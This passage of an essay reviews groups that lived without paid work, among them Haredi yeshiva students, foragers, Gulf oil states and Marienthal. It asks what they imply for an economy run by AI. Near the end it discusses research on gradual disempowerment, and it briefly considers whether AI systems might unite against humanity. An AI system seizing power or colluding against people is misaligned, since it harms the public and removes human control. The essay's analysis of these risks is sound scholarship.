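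Another economist, Yoram Weiss, pointed out that by the time a man is 40 his neighbours surely know whether he is committed. Berman replied that older students say they are still at risk, because they have never been tested outside the yeshiva. He added that they will soon need the community's help to buy apartments for their children. The second reply is more convincing, but it suggests that some men stay more to keep their neighbours' support than to show how committed they are. *Club Theory and The Ultra-Orthodox Jewish Community* (Rosenberg, 2001) argues that some of Berman's assumptions and predictions don't match how Haredim behave.

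A later change in the law allowed a better test. In 2014 the government gave Haredi men aged 22 and over a one-off exemption from the draft, then lowered the usual exemption age from 35 to 24. In research summarised by the Bank of Israel, Avraham Zupnik and Noam Zussman compared the affected men with younger men who still had to study to avoid the draft. Among 26-year-olds, the share in yeshiva fell by 8.6 percentage points and the share with jobs rose by 5 points. About seven in eight of those who would have been studying without the change kept studying.

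Berman was therefore right that the draft alone does not keep most men in yeshiva. But by his reasoning they should eventually leave much earlier, because nobody can suspect an exempt 30-year-old of studying to avoid the army. Zupnik and Zussman's data end in 2018, which may be too soon for expectations to have changed. Even so, the share of Haredi men with jobs has risen only from 52% in 2015 to 54% now.

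Cahaner and Malach think increased state support for students probably stopped the move of Haredi men into work, as Berman would expect. The Haredi Institute partly blames attempts to draft Haredi men who have official jobs, because the attempts give men another reason to stay enrolled as students.

### Wives' work

In 1995 the average family with a father in yeshiva had 4.5 children at home and an income of about $1,150 a month, 42% of the average for two-parent families in Israel. Berman calculated that the family earned only 18% of this income, nearly all from the wife's job. Stipends provided about 39% and child allowances 32%. The Haredi population was doubling every 16 to 18 years, and Berman warned that state support could not keep growing at that rate.

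Nearly thirty years later, the community is still poor but has not gone bankrupt. One reason is that many more Haredi women have jobs, 81% now compared with just over half in 2002. The Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, says the wife's salary is generally a Haredi household's main source of income.

Haredi schools prepare girls for paid work. In 2022–23, 77% of Haredi girls took at least one school-leaving exam, compared with 16% of boys. Haredi women earn about 73 shekels an hour, 11% more than Haredi men, according to Israel National News. *Educated and Ignorant* (1994), anthropologist Tamar El-Or's study of women in the Hasidic community of Gur, found that the women valued their religious classes but learned in them that serious scholarship was for men.

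Haredi women also have an average of 6.5 children, and many work part time because of them. A typical Haredi mother therefore has to do far more work than most women in rich countries, and much of her husband's freedom from paid work depends on the work she does.

### Whether study makes them satisfied

In a 2012 survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, 66% of Haredim said they were very satisfied with their lives. The Jerusalem Post reported figures of 41% for other religious Jews, 31% for traditional Jews and 30% for secular Jews. In a government survey published in 2019, 98% of Haredim said they were satisfied, more than in any other group. Haredim also report the least stress, loneliness and depression, according to World Israel News.

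Their health seems better than their incomes would predict. Dov Chernichovsky and Chen Sharony of the Taub Center found that a larger share of Haredim than of other Israelis reported good health, and that Jews in Haredi cities lived longer than expected. They linked this to strong social ties. Life expectancy is especially useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how people answer survey questions.

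The biggest weakness in this evidence is that the satisfaction figures cover all Haredim, including most of the women and about half of the men, who have jobs. To find out whether study makes men satisfied, researchers would need to compare Haredi men who study with similar Haredi men who work, and the published figures don't include this comparison.

Religion explains some of the difference. Religious Jews outside the Haredi community usually work, and they were 11 percentage points more likely than secular Jews to be very satisfied. Haredim were another 25 points more likely, but they are also more devout, so religion may explain part of that gap too.

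Family and friends probably contribute to Haredi satisfaction too. About 80% of Haredim said they were very happy with their family relationships, according to The Jewish Press (2015). They have large families, live close together and volunteer a lot. The survey figures are not adjusted for any of this, and a working community with equally strong ties might be just as satisfied.

Some Haredim may also feel obliged to say they are happy. The Taub researchers warned that the Haredi community frowns on complaining, especially in a secular survey. Gilad Malach, who has studied Haredim for years at the Israel Democracy Institute, told Bloomberg Businessweek, "I’m not sure we can trust that they live in paradise." But this pressure doesn't seem to stop all complaints, since only about a quarter of Haredim say they are satisfied with their finances, roughly the same share as among other Jews.

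Finally, unhappy people may leave the community, and surveys then no longer count them as Haredi. Cahaner and Malach say that most recruits the army lists as Haredi no longer consider themselves ultra-Orthodox, but this gives little idea of how many people leave in total. If one in ten people raised Haredi left, and none of them was very satisfied, including them would lower the 66% in the 2012 survey to about 59%, still well above the other groups.

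Haredim are therefore probably more satisfied than other Israelis, though by less than the surveys suggest. Their satisfaction is good evidence that a poor community where many men have no job can be content, but much weaker evidence that study is the cause.

### Harari's model for life after work

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari called this way of life "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly without work. *Yuval Harari and Religion* (Rosen, 2018) quotes the passage at length. Harari writes that about half of Haredi men never work, and that they are poor but more satisfied than any other part of Israeli society. He attributes their satisfaction to their close community and the meaning they find in study and ritual. He thinks secular Israelis may come to see the Haredim as a model for the future as robots and AI take over jobs.

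About half of Haredi men have no job at any given time, but many who are studying at 25 go to work later, so it is an exaggeration to say that these men never work. Harari's claim about the men's satisfaction is also hard to support from the surveys, because they combine students, workers and wives.

Rosen, a rabbi who trained at a yeshiva in Jerusalem, welcomed Harari's praise of Orthodox Judaism but objected that many Orthodox Jews have neither the mind nor the temperament for a life of study. A piece in The Jewish Chronicle argued on religious grounds that Jews should study the Torah in order to put it into practice, and that a workplace is a good place to act on it.

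The Haredim would also be hard to copy without their faith. In an earlier article, Harari compared religion to a virtual reality game in which believers collect points. John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, replied in an essay for the think tank IEET that believers don't experience religion as a game, because they think God made the rules. Danaher accepted that people find a great deal of meaning in things they know are games, such as football. But these people usually have jobs and families as well, so their enjoyment doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

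A secular society could easily provide timetables, study partners and ranks, as universities already do, but it would have more trouble persuading everyone that the results matter. Haredi students are confident that their results matter partly because their community limits contact with people who disagree. That isolation comes with the pressure to conform that Collier describes in other close groups.

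Leaving is also difficult. Few Haredi boys get a secular education past their early teens, so a man who wants to leave has few qualifications. He may also lose much of his social circle. Yossi Levi, who grew up Haredi and became an army major, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he couldn't have sat and studied all day, and that "there is no choice in Haredi society." Others have combined Haredi life with work, for example by founding technology companies.

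### The dispute over the draft

Soon after Israel's founding, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion exempted 400 religious scholars from military service. Many were refugees from European yeshivas that the Nazis had destroyed. In 1977 the government removed the limit on the number of exemptions. In 2024 only 2,560 Haredi men entered the army.

Israelis who serve in the military resented this long before the war that began in October 2023, and they resent it more now that reservists have spent long periods away from their jobs and families. Haredi households also pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households, largely because they earn less. The economist Dan Ben-David told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2020 that Israel's "problems begin and end with the Haredim."

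The courts have mostly sided with the critics. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the exemption was unequal, but the government got several extensions. In 2024 the court ordered an end to state subsidies for students liable for the draft. Leading rabbis tried to replace the money with donations from American Jews, according to The Forward's *‘An earthquake in Israel’*. The Israel Democracy Institute says the government then defied the court by refusing to draw up a plan to enforce the draft.

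Haredim can resist because they vote largely as a bloc in a closely divided parliament. For decades their parties have joined governments of the left and the right in return for money and exemptions. The Jerusalem Post's *Ultra-Orthodox party holds Knesset hostage over draft exemption bills* reports that in June 2026 one Haredi party held up votes in parliament to force through exemption bills. Israel National News' *Knesset passes law to halt arrests of haredi draft dodgers* (2026) reports that in July parliament passed a law to halt the arrest of Haredi draft evaders, and that opponents challenged it in court.

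The election of 27 October 2026 weakened Shas, one of the two Haredi parties, but left the other, the mainly Ashkenazi United Torah Judaism (UTJ), in a strong position. Shas fell from 11 seats to 6. Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026) reports that Shas lost the most support in working-class Sephardi areas, where many of its voters had not been Haredi. Neither main bloc won a majority. Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief whose bloc had promised to draft Haredim, needed either the Arab parties or UTJ to form a government. UTJ planned to offer him its support in return for a law exempting Haredim from the draft, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu ally offers Eisenkot path to PM, demands Haredi draft exemption* (2026).

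By the end of November, Eisenkot and UTJ had agreed to freeze arrests, exempt men aged 26 and over and give UTJ two ministries, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot, UTJ make progress in coalition talks despite deadlock over conscription law* (2026). On 3 December their negotiators agreed on a framework for conscription. Reports of its terms conflict. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) describes a target of drafting half of Haredi men and an exemption for Torah students. The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ near coalition agreement as Naftali Bennett abandoned by B'Yachad* cites a Haredi news site that found no quotas and no penalties for students. UTJ's rabbis, who had rejected two earlier deals, still had to approve this one.

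Haredi men have thus kept a great deal of bargaining power while doing little paid work and rarely serving in the army. Israeli politicians still need votes to govern, whereas Kuwaitis lost much of their bargaining power when the emir no longer needed their loyalty. But the arrangement depends on other Israelis being willing to work, pay taxes and fight. Haredim make up 23.5% of those eligible for military service, and All Israel News reports a projection that they will make up 40% by 2050. They would then have many more votes, but proportionally fewer other Israelis would be available to fund the stipends and serve in their place.

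## How far these cases apply to an economy run by AI

Harari took ultra-Orthodox students as a model for life after work. The anthropologist James Suzman, who has studied the Ju/'hoansi since the 1990s, uses foragers instead. In Quartz's *What the Kalahari Bushmen can teach us*, he argues that people came to prize constant work only when they took up farming. Foragers trusted the land to keep feeding them, so they stored nothing and stopped working when they had enough. Farmers had to guard against crop failure and could get more food only by working more. Suzman concludes that people are not "biologically hard-wired to work as we do", and that automation gives rich countries a chance to work less and stop chasing growth, though they would have to tackle inequality first.

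The evidence supports only part of Suzman's argument. His figure of about 15 hours a week leaves out more than half of the work that Lee counted. The Murngin and the Kwakwaka'wakw also competed for rank even though they did not farm. Suzman's examples do show that people can live without employers or fixed hours.

### Benanav's criticism

In *Making a Living*, a 2021 review of Suzman's book *Work* for The Nation, Aaron Benanav agrees that foragers had plenty of free time but doubts that their example is much use now. Foragers owned only what they could carry, and their neighbours could ask for any of it. Benanav thinks nobody in a rich country would accept either condition. Foragers with immediate-return economies also planned very little, whereas supplying billions of people with heating, electricity and transport takes a lot of planning.

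Benanav's main complaint is that Suzman has no theory of politics. *Work* mentions a basic income and taxes on wealth, but doesn't explain who would fight for them or how they could win. Benanav counts the power of the rich to set political rules among the main reasons that the short working week Keynes predicted never arrived. He also points out that Keynes later became less hopeful and came to think that investment would stop being profitable long before everyone's needs were met, which would leave many people short of work and the rest overworked.

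*Work* also contains a theory that undercuts its first one. Suzman suggests that living things tend to use up surplus energy, and that people therefore keep inventing jobs even when they have enough. If that is true, automation won't free anyone from work for long. Benanav replies that people could use up that energy just as well outside work, for example by throwing parties.

Benanav's criticism of Suzman on automation has aged less well. Suzman had repeated an estimate that machines would eliminate 47% of jobs by as early as 2030. Benanav replied that the estimate did not separate jobs machines would take over completely from jobs they would only change, and that later studies put the share of jobs eliminated at 14% over the coming decades. Those studies predate AI systems that can match human professionals on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. Freelance projects are not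 whole jobs, but 14% now looks like a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

The political criticism still holds. Suzman accepts that inequality has to be addressed first, so he and Benanav disagree less about the goal than about whether the example of foragers can help anyone reach it. The Ju/'hoansi stayed equal partly because anyone could leave and find food elsewhere, and no tax reform can give people in a city that option.

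### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to be too busy to worry about idleness, at least for a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he predicts a "surfeit of meaning". He thinks nearly every institution, from charities to film studios, will need rebuilding around AI, and that this will be the most ambitious task people have ever taken on. The United States took about forty years to make the best use of electricity, and Cowen expects making the best use of AI to take less time, but much more than a year or two.

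Meanwhile, Cowen thinks people will work harder, because those who learn to use AI early will get ahead. He thinks they will get their free time late in life, and points out that something similar has already happened, since people did not get Keynes's fifteen-hour week but did get much longer retirements. He expects new jobs in collecting data for AI systems, taking part in medical experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology.

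Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment, so his forecast mostly concerns a period when people still have work. It also rests largely on his impressions of himself and of the enthusiasts he calls "AI maniacs". He suggests perhaps two-thirds of London's well-paid, rule-following professionals could lose their position over 20 to 25 years. He expects them to find lesser jobs but thinks they may not feel their lives have much meaning.

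The Siane are the best example in his favour, because men who saved time with steel axes soon filled it with wars and bigger ceremonies. The people of Marienthal also had a great deal to rebuild, but their clubs emptied. A big task gives meaning mainly to people who have a part in it and enough money to live on.

### The trouble with a few striking cases

Researchers did not choose these groups at random. They went to Marienthal because a whole village had lost its mill, and historians write about Versailles partly because it was so extravagant. A town whose people lost their jobs and coped would have attracted less interest. Some contented or wealthy groups may also be missing because, like the Shakopee Mdewakanton, they guard their privacy.

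On the Australian settlements, conquest and poverty make free time look more harmful than it may be. They can also make foraging look worse than it was. Benanav notes that farmers, empires and modern states had pushed most foragers off their land before Western travellers described them, so the travellers saw people living harder lives than their ancestors had.

Many of the groups also influenced one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton pointed out that if two peoples share a custom because one copied it from the other, they provide one piece of evidence, not two. The peoples of northern California may have shaped their customs in reaction to slave-owning neighbours. Much of what we know about foragers' leisure, equality and dependence on rations comes from the Ju/'hoansi alone. Writers influence one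 another too. The fifteen-hour week has appeared in many books and articles, but it comes mainly from Lee's one diary.

Fieldworkers' hopes can also bias their findings, though some have reported results that went against what they hoped to find. Jahoda and Lazarsfeld were socialists, yet they found that unemployed workers gave up on politics. Lee helped make foragers famous for their leisure, but later published figures for their other work. Such findings deserve more trust than Sahlins's claim that foragers wanted little, which suited his argument and which he hardly tested.

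The Cherokee payments are enough on their own to disprove the claim that unearned money is always harmful. But one case can't show what usually happens, and nobody can calculate from a dozen such groups how likely people are to live well in an economy run by AI.

### Other people's work

In nearly every case, some people still did the necessary work. Haredi scholars rely on their wives' wages and other Israelis' taxes, and Gulf citizens rely on migrants. The nobles of the Northwest Coast relied on slaves. Even the relief payments in Marienthal came from an economy in which most people had jobs.

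If machines did this work, nobody would have to be exploited to give others free time. Nor would anyone resent supporting people who don't work, the way many Israelis resent supporting Haredi students. But anyone whose rank depends on having servants or migrant workers below them would lose that rank.

Machines may also take over paid jobs long before they can look after a toddler. In that case, the people who do most of the child care and housework, usually women, would still have plenty of required work, as the women of Marienthal did. Average free time for the whole population could hide a large gap between men and women.

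### Control of the supply

Unlike a Ju/'hoan family, people living on the output of data centres, power stations and automated farms could not feed themselves with tools they had made. Theirs would be an extreme delayed-return economy in Woodburn's terms, because somebody has to build expensive equipment years before it produces anything, and somebody has to hold the rights to it, as nobles on the Northwest Coast held the rights to fishing places.

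The Ju/'hoansi living on rations at Tsumkwe are a better comparison for an economy run by AI than the same people twenty years earlier, when they could still leave for another camp. A guaranteed income that people could take anywhere would restore some of that freedom, if the payer could not easily cut them off.

### When everyone stops working

Unemployed people usually suffer partly because their neighbours have jobs. AI could change this by taking nearly everyone's job. The British finding that unemployment hurts less where it is common suggests that being out of work would then be less shameful.

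But people probably won't all lose their jobs at once. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites research suggesting that AI is more likely to complement high-income jobs than to replace them. If so, poorer workers will lose their jobs first and live for years beside people who still have theirs. They would suffer the ordinary stigma of unemployment, some of them perhaps for the rest of their working lives. A slow transition could also leave many more young people waiting for respectable jobs, like the men of Jimma and Meerut.

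### Competing with machines at everything else

People in these cases turned to scholarship, ceremony, science, craft and friendship in place of work. Their only competition in these pursuits was other people, which will no longer be true if machines can do them better.

AI's effect on an activity should vary with what people want from it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still play chess and admire its champions. Cowen expects the same of philosophy and music because he thinks audiences will care that a human made them. He is more pessimistic about people who earn respect by knowing things or solving problems. Darwin wanted to discover how barnacles and species had developed, and he might have found the work much less rewarding if a machine could have given him the answer in an afternoon.

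Haredi students may be better protected because they regard study itself as a duty, one they would still have even if a machine could answer any question about the Talmud. But Cowen thinks believers will increasingly take religious questions to AI systems instead of rabbis and priests, which could lower the standing of the best scholars.

Friendship may also face competition from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that AI companions can offer affection and patience that most people can't easily get from one another. Collier worries that people without jobs will live too much through their relationships, but they might instead find that their friends need them less. None of the groups described so far had a substitute for human company, so they provide no evidence about how people would respond to one.

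### Why people nobody needs may lose power

The most serious argument for pessimism is political. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears, and governments no longer gain anything by paying for schools or helping the unemployed back into work.

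*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI's effect on governments to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As this share rises towards the roughly 30% that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%, the paper expects governments to depend less on ordinary people. It also gives two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. A country can't run out of AI, so its rulers have less reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too.

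Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to take power. They think people influence the economy and the state both through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and because neither can function without them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, amounts to about 70%. Governments also have to be careful because they know soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced people, people would lose most of this second kind of influence and would then find it harder to defend the first.

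A basic income would not solve this problem and could make it worse. People would depend on payments from a government that relied less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would rely on the state to protect them from the economy just as the state had less reason to do so. Remote Aboriginal communities experienced the risk of this dependence when the Australian government abolished their fifteen-hour work scheme.

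Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have little say. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence in the states where they live. The Florida Seminole, with their casino-funded ceremonies, fit this description fairly well. In the worse outcome, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme version, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho sees the colonial devastation of Indigenous societies as the closest precedent.

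The Gulf states give more support to the milder outcome, since citizens there lost political power much more often than they lost their income.

### Generous and ruthless oil states

Not all rulers with oil revenue share it with their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s. From 1995 to 2014, each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources and had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman built public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

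Eibl and Hertog think rulers share wealth when they fear a revolt. If they are right, people can get a share without being useful, as long as rulers fear them. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can return to repression once the threat of revolt has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could end that threat permanently. Kuwait supports the first point, since its rulers took back power once they no longer feared Iraq. The point about surveillance and drones is a forecast that no past case can test.

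Oil may also be a misleading comparison. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies had to bargain with whoever governed the land above the oil, whereas AI companies offer to build their product in any country. A small country may therefore have less to bargain with than Kuwait did, even if it has its own data centres.

### Whether democracy and ownership would protect people

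Established democracies have handled oil wealth better than autocracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and a country like the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions were the cause.

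A bigger problem with relying on Norway is that its government still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Nauru is a closer comparison because migrants did most of the mining, and it kept holding elections even though it lost most of its money. Haredi parties also show that votes can be valuable even when the voters do little paid work, but this holds only while elections decide who governs.

Cowen raises a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He argues that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, yet society hardly ever gangs up on anyone except serious criminals, because groups don't cooperate well enough to do it. He expects AI systems in China and America to cooperate no better. He also thinks cheap AI will spread widely and that its many owners will keep each other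 in check.

This is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems would unite against humanity, but it is less reassuring about what governments and small groups might do. The Pechanga Band expelled members and Kuwait revoked people's citizenship without needing a worldwide conspiracy. Lone workers are also safer than Cowen suggests because they belong to a large class of people whose work others need. For example, someone who mistreats one nurse has to worry about how other nurses will respond.

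Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asked whether losing power is always bad. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. But most people are descended from those who gained. Aristocrats also lost power to other people, who could use it to improve their own lives. It is much less clear who would benefit if power passed to machines.

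People may also resist long before they become powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps because of what they fear it will do rather than what it has done. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even dictators may become less secure, since they would face more unemployed and angry citizens and rely on machines that feel no loyalty.

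The historical evidence for this is mixed. The unemployed in Marienthal mostly withdrew from politics, but students in Meerut and citizens of Kuwait protested. Resistance also won't necessarily protect democracy. Transformer notes that just over 30% of German workers were unemployed in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

Broad ownership is probably the most practical of the proposed protections. If everyone owned shares in the companies that run AI, their income would come from ownership rather than from benefits that a minister could simply cut. The Eastern Cherokee have something like this, and it has served most of them well. But shares are only worth having if courts enforce the owners' rights and police obey the courts. Members expelled by the Pechanga Band had a share and a vote, but they had almost nowhere to appeal their expulsion.
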